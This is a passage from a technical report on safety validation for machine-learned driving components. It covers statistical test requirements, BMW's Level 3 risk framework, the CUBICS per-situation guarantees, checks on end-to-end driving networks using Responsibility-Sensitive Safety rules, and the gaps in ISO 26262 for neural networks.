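Showing a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Gottschalk and colleagues derive the same formula. An annex to ISO 21448 contains a version for distance driven, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025).

The framework's own estimate is less strict. After 10,000 tests without a failure, it puts the failure rate at about one in 10,000, but a component with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. The estimate is suitable for calculating average risk, but a carmaker who wants 95% confidence that a supplier meets the contract needs three times as many tests without a failure.

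Betschinske and colleagues point out that after a failure, the tester can't simply keep testing until the results improve, because this gives a bad system extra chances to pass. The supplier could decide in advance to allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 tests to demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000.

For whole vehicles, the formula requires an impossible amount of testing. Showing that a car causes fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour would take 20 million hours of driving without a severe injury, or about 2,300 years of continuous driving. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that showing directly that a perception system is safer than human drivers in Germany would require people to label 1.5 trillion images, at a cost of more than €1 trillion, even under their most favourable assumptions.

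Testing components requires far less data than testing the complete system. For the car between two lanes, showing that the system meets the allowed failure rate of one in two million would take six million encounters without a failure. If three equally good sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is about three times the square of the individual rate, so each sensor may miss one encounter in about 2,450. About 10,000 encounters without a miss by any sensor would establish this for all three together at 95% confidence. The engineers can use the same recorded encounters for every sensor.

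But the sensors must also fail independently. Showing this directly again takes six million encounters, because failures with a common cause must be rarer than one in two million. Component tests can therefore replace vehicle tests only if engineers have good reasons, beyond the test counts, to believe they have found the important common causes.

The tests must also resemble real driving. Because the scenario is rare, Werling and colleagues propose staging it 1,000 times on a test track, with speeds, positions and angles drawn at random in the proportions found in data from customers' cars. Engineers save the raw sensor data and can run each new software version on them without repeating the drives. But the developers must not see these recordings. If they retrain a network because of a miss in the recordings, its success on the same recordings is no longer independent evidence.

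### From pass or fail to a simulated collision

A violation rate still counts every violation equally. A sensor that detects a pedestrian at 45 metres instead of 50 violates the contract, but the car may still have room to stop. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s², the rate Werling and colleagues assume, stops within 20 metres, plus about 17 metres for each second of reaction time. Their risk calculation therefore uses the distance at which each sensor first locates the obstacle accurately enough.

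With two-out-of-three voting, the car brakes when the second sensor requests it. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h with a reaction time of half a second, and has to start reacting 28 metres from an obstacle to stop in time. The sensors detect the obstacle at 55, 26 and 12 metres. The second request therefore comes 2 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h. In a pass-or-fail count, this would be the same as a collision at 60 km/h.

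The simulation repeats such a calculation many times. Each run draws the traffic conditions, detection distances and braking errors at random from the Bayesian network, calculates the collision speed and looks up the chance of injury at that speed. In the example, 100,000 runs gave a 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ chance of a severe or fatal injury each time the scenario occurs. At one occurrence every 50 hours, the rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the budget for all scenarios combined.

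A sensitivity analysis then showed that, of all the inputs, speed contributed most to the risk, because faster cars detected the obstacle later and needed longer to stop. More accurate braking would hardly have helped. Werling and colleagues rejected a lower top speed because it would make the system much less useful. They also kept the delay that filters out brief false detections, since without it the car would brake needlessly more often.

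The data from customers' cars showed that vehicles tend to stop between lanes when the neighbouring lane is congested. The solution was to limit how much faster the BMW may drive than the traffic beside it. This brought the risk within the budget without any improvement to the networks, because a slower car can stop even if it detects the obstacle later. A supplier working only from a fixed requirement of 50 metres could not have found this solution.

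### The criticism of ISO/PAS 8800

Werling and colleagues follow ISO/PAS 8800 when they develop their networks, but they think it starts too late, because it assumes that someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the vehicle down into error rates and other measurable targets, and assigned them to the AI component under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They argue that neither of those two standards explains how to do this for Level 3 systems. ISO 26262 can't handle components that occasionally fail without being faulty, and ISO 21448 recommends the breakdown but "stays vague on how to accomplish that".

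*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) supports their reading of ISO/PAS 8800. It lists the safety requirements already allocated to the AI system among the inputs from which the standard derives AI safety requirements. Hawkins's stop-sign example also gives no figures for this breakdown.

A document about AI components can arguably leave the vehicle's overall risk to other standards. The criticism would then apply mainly to ISO 21448, and it is somewhat harsh there because the standard's annex includes several relevant calculations, which Betschinske and colleagues describe. One divides the acceptable rate of harm by the probability that a given misbehaviour leads to harm, which gives an acceptable rate for the misbehaviour. Another uses redundancy to set a separate target for each channel, provided that engineers analyse whether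 the channels are independent. But Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the amount of test driving, including these, and found substantial shortcomings in all of them.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the criticism. ISO has since issued ISO/TS 5083, which BSI publishes in Britain as *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025). It came out two months after the BMW framework and gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. However, BSI notes that it exempts systems already in use or under development at the time, which include Personal Pilot L3.

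### The product today

BMW no longer offers the system on the current 7 Series. The option cost €6,000 when it went on sale in Germany in March 2024, according to BMWBLOG, whereas a newer Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road, costs €1,450 on the iX3. In February, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reported that BMW would drop the system with the April facelift because it was expensive and drivers could use it in few situations. In November, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that BMW cited weak demand and was continuing development.

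None of these reports gives safety as the reason. Werling and colleagues wrote in 2025 that monitoring of customers' cars showed the system operating as expected, but they published no mileage, failure counts or comparison with the predicted injury rates. Weak sales also limit how many hours of driving data BMW can collect to check those predictions.

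## A pedestrian detector with a separate guarantee for each situation

Carmakers can also use data from cars on the road to update the contract itself. In shadow mode, a network processes live camera images without influencing the car, so engineers can count its mistakes without putting anyone at risk. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the Technical University of Munich, keeps a separate count of mistakes for each combination of conditions, such as weather and light.

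### Why one failure rate misleads

Suppose a network detects 99% of pedestrians in dry weather and 80% in heavy rain. If 5% of the pedestrians in the data appear in heavy rain, the overall detection rate is 98%. With 100,000 pedestrians, the statistical error in that figure is only about 0.1 percentage points, but the figure overstates the detection rate in heavy rain by 18 points. More data with the same mix of weather would reduce the statistical error but not the 18-point gap.

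CUBICS therefore divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations. Engineers choose a few dimensions, such as rain (yes or no), wind (low or high) and time (day or night). Each combination of values is one situation, so these three dimensions give eight. The contract's assumption becomes a set of probabilities for the situation the car is in. Each situation has its own guarantee, such as the probability that the network detects a pedestrian on a rainy, windy night.

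A guarantee here is an estimate of how well the network performs, with a measure of how much evidence supports that estimate, so it is weaker than a guarantee in a purchasing agreement. CUBICS doesn't set the required detection rate or include a tolerance Δ. A carmaker still has to derive both from the vehicle's behaviour, and can then use CUBICS to see in which situations the network meets them.

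### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

CUBICS expresses each guarantee in subjective logic, a system for reasoning with probabilities that keeps a lack of evidence separate from evidence of failure. For r successes and s failures, it calculates three numbers that add up to 1:

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, usually 2 when there are two possible outcomes. With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. After 98 successes and 2 failures, belief is 98/102 = 0.961, and disbelief and uncertainty are each 2/102 = 0.020.

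To get a single probability, the method divides the uncertainty between success and failure:

expected success rate = belief + a × uncertainty

The base rate a is the success rate that engineers assume before seeing any data. With a = 0.5, the result is 0.971, or a failure rate of 2.9%. This is the same estimate as in BMW's framework.

The uncertainty depends only on the number of observations, so 50 successes and 50 failures would also give 0.020. It is therefore not a margin of error. For the 98 successes and 2 failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 6.1%, twice the estimate. A contract should use that limit rather than the expected value.

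### Combining the situations

An earlier version of the method, by Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, had only two cases, one in which the contract's assumption holds and one in which it doesn't. CUBICS extends the same rule to any number of situations:

overall success rate = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × success rate in it)

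The network from the first example would detect 98.6% of pedestrians in a region where 2% of them appear in heavy rain, and 95.2% where 20% do. A carmaker that wants to sell the car in a wetter country can recalculate the overall detection rate without new tests, as long as rain affects the network the same way there.

CUBICS calculates the probability of a situation by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, as if they were independent. But bad conditions often occur together. If it rains 10% of the time and is windy 10% of the time, multiplying gives a 1% chance of both at once. If half of all rain comes with high wind, the true figure is 5%. The overall rate then gives what may be the worst situation only a fifth of the weight it should have.

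### When the car isn't sure about the weather

When the car's situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the probability of dry weather is 80% and that of rain is 20%, and the network misses a pedestrian, CUBICS counts 0.8 of a failure for the dry situation and 0.2 for the rainy one.

This rule ignores what the miss indicates about the weather. If the network misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 20% in heavy rain, Bayes' rule raises the probability of rain from 20% before the miss to 83% after it. CUBICS still assigns only 20% of the miss to rain, so it underestimates the miss rate in rain and overestimates it in dry weather.

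Herd and colleagues first tried the method in a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates. Over 5,000 cycles, the estimates approached the true rates, though they stayed less certain for rare situations. But the simulation always provided the true situation, so the method never had to split an observation among several situations.

### The test on BDD100K

They then applied CUBICS to YOLOv12, an object detector they had trained on BDD100K, a public dataset of 100,000 labelled driving images. They sorted the 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day. Each labelled person counted as one trial, which was a success if the network detected the person. The expected success rate therefore estimates recall, the share of people detected.

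| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The network did very poorly in fog, which the overall figure does not show. That figure is also slightly higher than the one for clear days, so the conditions people consider easiest were not especially easy for this network.

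Herd and colleagues recommend improving the network in situations where recall and uncertainty are both low, and testing more where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is high. They put foggy dawn in the second group, although its recall of 25% is inadequate. If the 22 people were independent trials, a 95% interval for recall would run from about 10% to 44%, well below the clear-day figure.

The results for the 22 people probably weren't independent. According to *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), the validation set has only 13 foggy images, so some of the people must share an image. One very dense patch of fog could explain many of the misses. The uncertainty of 0.0833 doesn't reflect this, because the formula counts people rather than images.

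The comparison with a single pooled rate is less convincing than the table. When Herd and colleagues combined the results for each situation into one figure, the expected recall was again 65.3%, but the uncertainty was 21 times as large as for the pooled count. They conclude that the pooled figure can understate the uncertainty. However, they weighted the situations by how often they occurred in the data, which makes the weighted average equal to all detected people divided by all people. This is the same estimate from the same data, so ordinary statistics would give the same margin of error. Much of the extra uncertainty probably comes from the formula, which gives every situation its own prior weight of 2 and so, with 15 situations, for example, includes that weight 15 times. The pooled figure is inaccurate when the mix of conditions on the road differs from the mix in the data.

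### Priors and misjudged weather

The choice of base rate, a, has almost no effect where there is plenty of data. Raising a from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the expected recall from 64.99% to 65.03% on clear days, but from 21.7% to 28.3% at foggy dawn.

With very little data, the base rate largely determines the result. The validation set contained one truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it. CUBICS gives an expected recall of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. Herd and colleagues prefer this to a recall of 0% based on one truck. Their preference is reasonable as long as nobody uses the 33% as a guarantee. At 95% confidence, the same calculation shows only that recall is above 2.5%.

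Misjudged weather is a greater danger. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into other situations, as if the car had mistaken the weather. They report that this makes the situations look more alike but doesn't lead to false precision. Their formulas show otherwise for foggy dawn:

| Share of clear-day evidence wrongly recorded as foggy dawn | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
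|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.083 |
| 1% | 51% | 0.030 |
| 10% | 63% | 0.004 |

An error of 1% doubles the apparent recall in fog and cuts the uncertainty by almost two thirds. At 10%, the network appears to do better in fog at dawn than on a rainy night. Clear days are so much more common than foggy dawns that even a good weather classifier could mislabel enough clear-day results to fill most of the foggy count. Engineers could reduce the problem by counting an observation as fog only when an independent source, such as a nearby weather station, confirms it.

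### Too many situations, too little data

Every added dimension multiplies the number of situations. The conditions listed for the stop-sign detector had 1,728 combinations. Showing a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 for each combination would take about 52 million tests in total, without a failure. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, in which similar situations share some of their evidence, but this sharing brings back part of the assumption they wanted to avoid.

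Using fewer situations makes the other main assumption, that the failure rate within each situation is stable, less plausible. For example, a network may miss people in dark clothing far more often than others at night. The 65% recall on clear days also combines nearby pedestrians with distant or half-hidden ones, whom the car may not need to detect yet. A carmaker would want to divide situations by distance before almost anything else, because missing someone 10 metres ahead is much more dangerous than missing someone far away.

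Failure rates can also change over time, and CUBICS gives old and new observations equal weight. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that reacts faster, using a traffic cone detector. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. If it then failed in ten frames in a row, a plain count would lower the belief only from 95.6% to 95.2%. Their rule also moves belief directly to disbelief whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. This works well as an alarm, but the result is no longer an estimate of the failure rate, so a carmaker can't compare it with a limit in the contract.

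CUBICS also covers only one component so far. ScenicProver combines the contracts of several components for emergency braking, but Herd and colleagues leave this step to future work.

### Who decides what was really there

Counting successes and failures requires knowing the correct answers. People had labelled the BDD100K images, and a simulator supplied the true positions of the traffic cones, but a customer's car has no such source of correct answers.

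*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes two ways to establish the truth afterwards. If the system's decision didn't change what happened next, engineers can check it against later sensor data. If the car braked, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so they have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. Salako and Muhammad don't model errors in these judgements.

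When a pedestrian detector runs in shadow mode, later images can reveal people it missed, because a person becomes easier to see as the car gets closer. But if no sensor ever registers a pedestrian, nobody records the miss, and the estimated guarantee is too high. This is most likely in fog and darkness, where the estimate matters most.

### What retraining does to the evidence

When engineers retrain the network, all the existing counts describe a network that is no longer in the car. Adding new results to those counts would be dangerous because, as *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) explains, the more data engineers have on an old system, the more slowly the estimate approaches the new system's failure rate. Damage from retraining would therefore take longest to show in the situations with the most data. If retraining lowered the detector's clear-day recall from 65%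 to 50%, the running total would still show 62% after 1,000 more people.

The opposite policy is to start collecting evidence again from zero. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think it is reasonable to call this too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable.

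Retraining may not be a small change, though, because it can alter every parameter in the network. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flips" for cases that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. A detector's recall could rise from 65% to 70% because the new network detects 8% of people that the old one missed, but misses 3% that the old one detected. If most of that 3% appear on rainy nights, the guarantee for rainy nights no longer holds, even though the network is better overall. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reduces such flips in image classifiers by also training the new network to imitate the old one.

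Statisticians have looked for ways to give old evidence partial weight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven without failure in winter and must now be shown to be safe in summer. In their example, if the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They keep the software the same throughout and leave changes to it for future work.

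*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studied a new system and found that even certainty about an improvement doesn't justify reusing the old estimate. In one example, the old system fails about once in 1,000 uses on average, with considerable uncertainty, and the new one passes 100,000 tests. Using the old estimate as the starting point for the new system gives about 9 failures per million uses. But if we know only that the new system is no worse, the figure could be 26 per million. The improvement might have turned a very bad system into a mediocre one, which is more likely to pass the tests than a very bad one.

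*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls for methods that identify which evidence a change affects, so that engineers don't have to choose between reusing all of it and repeating all of it. For a detector, the recordings are the evidence most likely to remain valid. A pedestrian who stood at the roadside in fog was there whichever network was running, so engineers can run the new network on the stored images and count its successes and failures again, as BMW's engineers do with their test-track data. They can't do this if a fleet uploads only the counts.

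The recount is valid only for images that the engineers did not use in retraining. Keeping images out of retraining is a drawback in rare situations, because the new network could learn the most from the few foggy images in which the old network missed someone.

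## End-to-end driving networks without a separate perception output

The contracts described so far limit the error of a quantity that engineers can read, such as a lane position, a box around a pedestrian or a battery's charge. An end-to-end driving network may produce no such quantity. Engineers train it as a single piece to turn camera images and other sensor data into the path the car should follow, or directly into steering and acceleration. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, described such a network at Tesla, whose cars no longer explicitly detect vehicles and road edges before deciding what to do. A carmaker can't require the distance to the car in front to be accurate to within 1 metre if the network never outputs a distance.

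### What remains visible in two systems

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the architecture of one such network. The network outputs a short text that links the driving decision to its causes, and a path of 64 future positions and headings, a tenth of a second apart. It represents this path as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, so engineers can read how hard the car will brake at each moment.

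*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a separate training loss for each output. The text loss is low when the network gives a high probability to each word of a reference explanation. The path loss trains the network to turn random numbers step by step into the acceleration and curvature of a reference drive. Neither loss measures whether the car keeps a safe distance, so a network that copied a recorded driver who followed too closely would have a low loss.

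NVIDIA then trained the network further with rewards, including one for paths that match the text. In simulation, the network left the road 35% less often than a version that only predicted paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA adds a second system in production cars. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, writes that the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines end-to-end driving software with a parallel "classical safety stack".

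Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses an intermediate design. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its model exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the model learned in training. Engineers can train all the parts together, as in an end-to-end network, but the model also outputs objects and road layout in a readable form. A separate layer in the car checks every path.

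### The case against fixed interfaces

Proponents of end-to-end training argue that an interface chosen by hand discards information. An object detector typically passes on a box and a label, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) points out that this leaves out the surrounding scene. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) compares a street where school has just let out with a motorway with one congested lane. The free space in front of the car can look much the same in both, but a child is likely to run into that space only on the street. Elluswamy calls the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and adds that uncertainty is hard to pass through it.

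Ullrich and colleagues also mention a mismatch in objectives. Engineers train a separate perception module for accuracy, but accuracy matters only as far as it affects driving. End-to-end training can concentrate on the errors that affect driving. NVIDIA is similarly studying which perception failures a car can safely ignore.

This is a good argument against a single fixed tolerance, but a tolerance derived from the vehicle's behaviour can vary with the situation, as it did for lane keeping. The loss of information is harder to answer, because a contract that limits the error of a bounding box can't recover the information the box leaves out.

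Elluswamy also argues that human preferences are hard to write as code. Drivers differ in how early they brake, and a car facing a large puddle may do better to use an empty oncoming lane. But a contract can leave such decisions to the network within safe limits. For example, it can require the car to brake before the last safe moment without specifying exactly when.

### A rule for the planned path

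The simplest contract for a path, which requires it to stay within Δ of a human driver's path, can reject a path that is just as good, because a car can often pass an obstacle on either side. Waymo's public competition for end-to-end networks allows for this by providing three paths for each scene, with human ratings from 0 to 10. The score compares the network's path with the closest of the three, using a "trust region" around it. This score is useful for ranking networks, but it is an average over 11 types of scenario, and a car on the road has no rated path to compare with.

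Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) needs no reference path. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a set of mathematical rules for careful driving. The rule for following another car gives a minimum distance:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The symbols are:

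- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ: the rear car's response time.
- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min: the least braking the rear car then applies.
- b_max: the hardest braking the front car is assumed to apply.

The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres and the front car 25, so the minimum distance is about 29.4 metres. If the gap were only 25 metres, the rear car would hit the front one at about 24 km/h in the worst case the rule allows.

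| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 29.4 m |
| The rear car brakes at 7 m/s² | 16.8 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 34.4 m |
| The response time is 1 second | 44.4 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 54.4 m |

The rule also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too short, so it translates directly into a contract. The contract assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and never reverses. It guarantees that the rear car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This prevents a rear-end collision because the gap must first shrink to the minimum, and from that moment the required response leaves enough room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with a theorem prover.

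For a network like Alpamayo-R1, a program can check this guarantee on the planned accelerations. Once the gap is too short, the first five values may be at most 2 m/s², and from the sixth on they must be −5 m/s² or lower until the gap is safe. But the network can make a plan in 99 milliseconds. If it replans ten times a second, each plan could delay braking by half a second and pass the check, and the car would never brake. The checker therefore has to count the half second from the moment the gap became too short, not from the start of each plan.

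The formula also requires b_min to be smaller than b_max. A carmaker whose cars brake well might set b_min above b_max, and the cars could then come closest while both are still moving. *ScenePilot* (2026) works out this case. If a rear car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² and a front car at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², the formula gives a gap of 6.3 metres, ignoring the response time, but the rear car needs 12.5 metres.

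The rule also needs parameter values, which the Mobileye researchers want regulators to choose, because a high b_max makes cars block traffic and a low one makes the assumption false more often. The IEEE 2846-2022 standard already formalises assumptions about how other road users can reasonably behave, according to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the required response can also be harsh. In the example, a car half a metre too close has to brake at 5 m/s². A good network would normally keep a longer distance, so the rule would rarely apply.

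### The checker needs a tolerance of its own

To apply the rule, the checker needs the gap to the car in front and that car's speed. The planned path contains neither, so another component has to measure them, and an ordinary tolerance contract can cover that component.

Suppose the checker measures the front car's speed as 20 m/s, and its contract allows errors of up to 1 m/s in speed and 1 metre in distance. The checker must then allow for the front car travelling at 19 m/s and being 1 metre closer than measured, which raises the required measured gap from 29.4 to 32.8 metres. If the contract allowed speed errors of up to 3 m/s, the required gap would be 37.3 metres. Engineers can decide how much extra distance is acceptable and calculate the tolerances from that.

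The result is only as good as the checker's perception, which should fail independently of the driving network. NVIDIA's design is promising here because its parallel software has its own safety-certified perception and planning stack. Waymo's design is less clear, because the readable objects that support its safety validation come from the same model that produces the path. If the checking layer relied only on those objects, it would also miss any car the model missed. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida calls the way Waymo combines end-to-end and modular learning a mystery.

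Waymo's checking layer is also partly learned. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as a separate AI-based system that tests every path against physical limits and traffic laws. The learned components may let the layer handle more situations than a simple monitor could, but they mean that the layer also needs a contract and test evidence.

### Outputs that explain the path

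End-to-end networks can produce readable outputs besides the path. Tesla's engineers can query their network for nearby objects, traffic lights, road boundaries and the space that obstacles occupy, or for an explanation in plain language. They use these outputs for debugging, and Elluswamy thinks the outputs also give "some guarantees" about safety.

A carmaker could set a tolerance for the position of each reported object, but meeting it would provide little evidence about the path. The network could correctly report a pedestrian and still plan a path through them. Elluswamy notes that only the control actions matter in the car. In Alpamayo-R1, the part that produces the path has access to the model's internal data on the images as well as its written explanation, so the path doesn't have to follow from the explanation.

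A more useful clause would require the outputs to agree, such as by forbidding any path through space that the network marks as occupied. A violation would reveal a fault without labeled data. Agreement is weaker evidence that the outputs are correct, because both depend on the same internal features and can miss the same pedestrian. NVIDIA reports that its additional training improved the consistency between explanation and path by 37%, but a carmaker can't work out from a relative improvement how often the two still disagree.

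### Rules for the internal representation

Engineers can also apply rules to the embeddings themselves. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, propose a way to do this without first converting the embeddings into objects and distances. It relies on the tendency of trained networks to give similar scenes similar embeddings:

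1. Engineers choose reference images of a situation, such as a robot's gripper that isn't holding anything, and compute their embeddings.
2. While the robot works, the monitor measures the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference.
3. If this distance is at most a threshold ε, the monitor treats the situation as present.
4. Logical operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" combine these judgements over time.

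In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distances for four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The rule "the gripper is always empty" holds for the first three images and fails for the fourth, in which the robot has grasped the object.

Kapoor and colleagues compared the monitor's judgements with the true situation, using the F1 score:

| Test | Embedding monitor | Best alternative tested |
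|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle that must reach or avoid places | 0.80–0.85 | – |
| Simulated robot arms, average of three tasks | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Recordings of real robot arms | 0.81 | 0.39 |

The monitor also identified the correct order of events in every run of the vehicle simulation and in four of the five real recordings. In the fifth, different phases of the task had overlapping embeddings.

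With the threshold that best balanced missed detections against false alarms, the monitor recognised 83% of the moments when the simulated vehicle had reached its goal. A more cautious threshold, set by conformal prediction, raised this to 93% but produced more false alarms. These results are encouraging for robotics but far from what a car needs, because missing 7% of dangerous moments would be unacceptable for a monitor meant to stop a car. None of the tests involved road driving.

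The threshold is also difficult to put in a contract. Like the feature disturbance κ in Cheng's lane-centre work, it has no physical unit, so engineers cannot derive its value of 0.409 from a braking distance. If the monitor uses the driving network's own embeddings, they have to recalibrate ε whenever they retrain the network. A separate encoder would avoid this, but the monitor would then check the scene rather than the driving network's representation of it.

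### What interfaces provide

Carmakers also use interfaces to divide evidence and responsibility. Ullrich and colleagues note that with fixed interfaces, engineers can update one module without assuring the whole system again. In an end-to-end network, a new camera or a correction for one type of road can change every output, so engineers have to repeat much more of the testing.

Faults are also harder to locate. Goyal and colleagues could attribute InterFuser's failures to perception or control because the system had separate outputs to check. If an end-to-end network brakes too late, the path alone doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the car ahead, misestimated its speed or predicted that it would turn off. The carmaker then can't tell whether to ask for a better sensor or different training data, and may not know which supplier is responsible. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues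 (2025) find that the risks of such systems are hard to identify comprehensively with existing safety analysis methods, and propose a method that also covers data collection and training.

Waymo makes a similar case against relying on one network. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it competes with companies that use end-to-end networks. But it has also given up part of the modular approach, replacing many small specialised models with a few large ones after its engineers found that the small ones became unmaintainable.

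Interfaces also don't guarantee that the whole car is safe. Ullrich and colleagues warn that modular assurance is limited when perception, prediction and planning influence one another. The car can then behave wrongly even if every module receives permissible values.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the interface and making its contract more detailed. They want large AI models to describe the scene for other software rather than control the vehicle directly. The contract would state the units, the coordinate system, the period for which a value is valid, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable. The component would also have to report "unknown" when those conditions fail. This is a research agenda, and they stress that such a contract documents the intended behaviour but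 doesn't by itself guarantee it.

A carmaker with an end-to-end network could still use such a contract for the checker's perception. The contract would cover the gap and speed needed for the following-distance rule. It would not cover the child who might run out from beside the school bus unless engineers added a rule for that situation and an output that identifies it.

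## What a standard for tolerance contracts would have to require

A carmaker and a supplier can write their own tolerance contract, but each pair has to decide for itself what counts as a violation and how many test drives are enough. A standard could settle both questions for all of them. The obvious candidate, ISO 26262, makes an assumption that learned components don't satisfy.

### The assumption of a complete specification

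Under ISO 26262, engineers write safety requirements for the vehicle, refine them step by step into software requirements, and check each step against the one before. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, credit Spanfelner and colleagues with pointing out that this process works only if someone has fully specified what the component should do. A finite set of training examples can't replace that specification.

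Engineers can write a top-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and trace it to the hazard of hitting one, but they get stuck at the next level down, where they have to define a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories of this kind and that people also need examples. If that is right, more careful writing won't produce a complete specification.

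Engineers can fully specify what a tolerance contract guarantees, even though they can't specify how to meet the guarantee. For example, a contract can require a component to measure the distance to the car in front to within 1 metre. That requirement is exact, and engineers lack only a rule for recognising the car in the image.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) estimates how much of ISO 26262 depends on having a specification. The paper calculates what share of the standard's recommended methods for checking software remains usable in two situations, giving double weight to the highly recommended methods.

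| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people can't interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A neural network with a good contract is in the second row. The contract makes nearly all the testing methods usable, but most of the verification methods, such as having a colleague read through the code, still cannot be used.

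ISO 26262 also treats software failures differently from hardware failures. Salay and Czarnecki note that engineers may accept a very low failure rate for a hardware part, because nobody can eliminate random breakdowns, but must assess every failed software test carefully. A learned component is software, but its test error is rarely zero, so a standard for tolerance contracts needs an allowed violation rate, as in BMW's framework.

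Salay and colleagues also recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end networks, because the standard assumes a stable structure of separate components. Several carmakers and suppliers have since moved toward end-to-end networks.

### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring engineers to write as much of a specification as they can. A partial specification is a formal condition that every input of a certain kind and its output must satisfy. It can allow several outputs for an input but must allow at least one, whereas a complete specification allows exactly one.

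A tolerance contract fits this definition well. With a Δ of 0.4 metres, it allows any value within 0.4 metres of the true one. But engineers can check it only on images for which they have a separate measurement of the true value. Salay and Czarnecki describe a similar difficulty, which they call the grounding problem. A formula can define a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, but each of those parts then needs a definition too.

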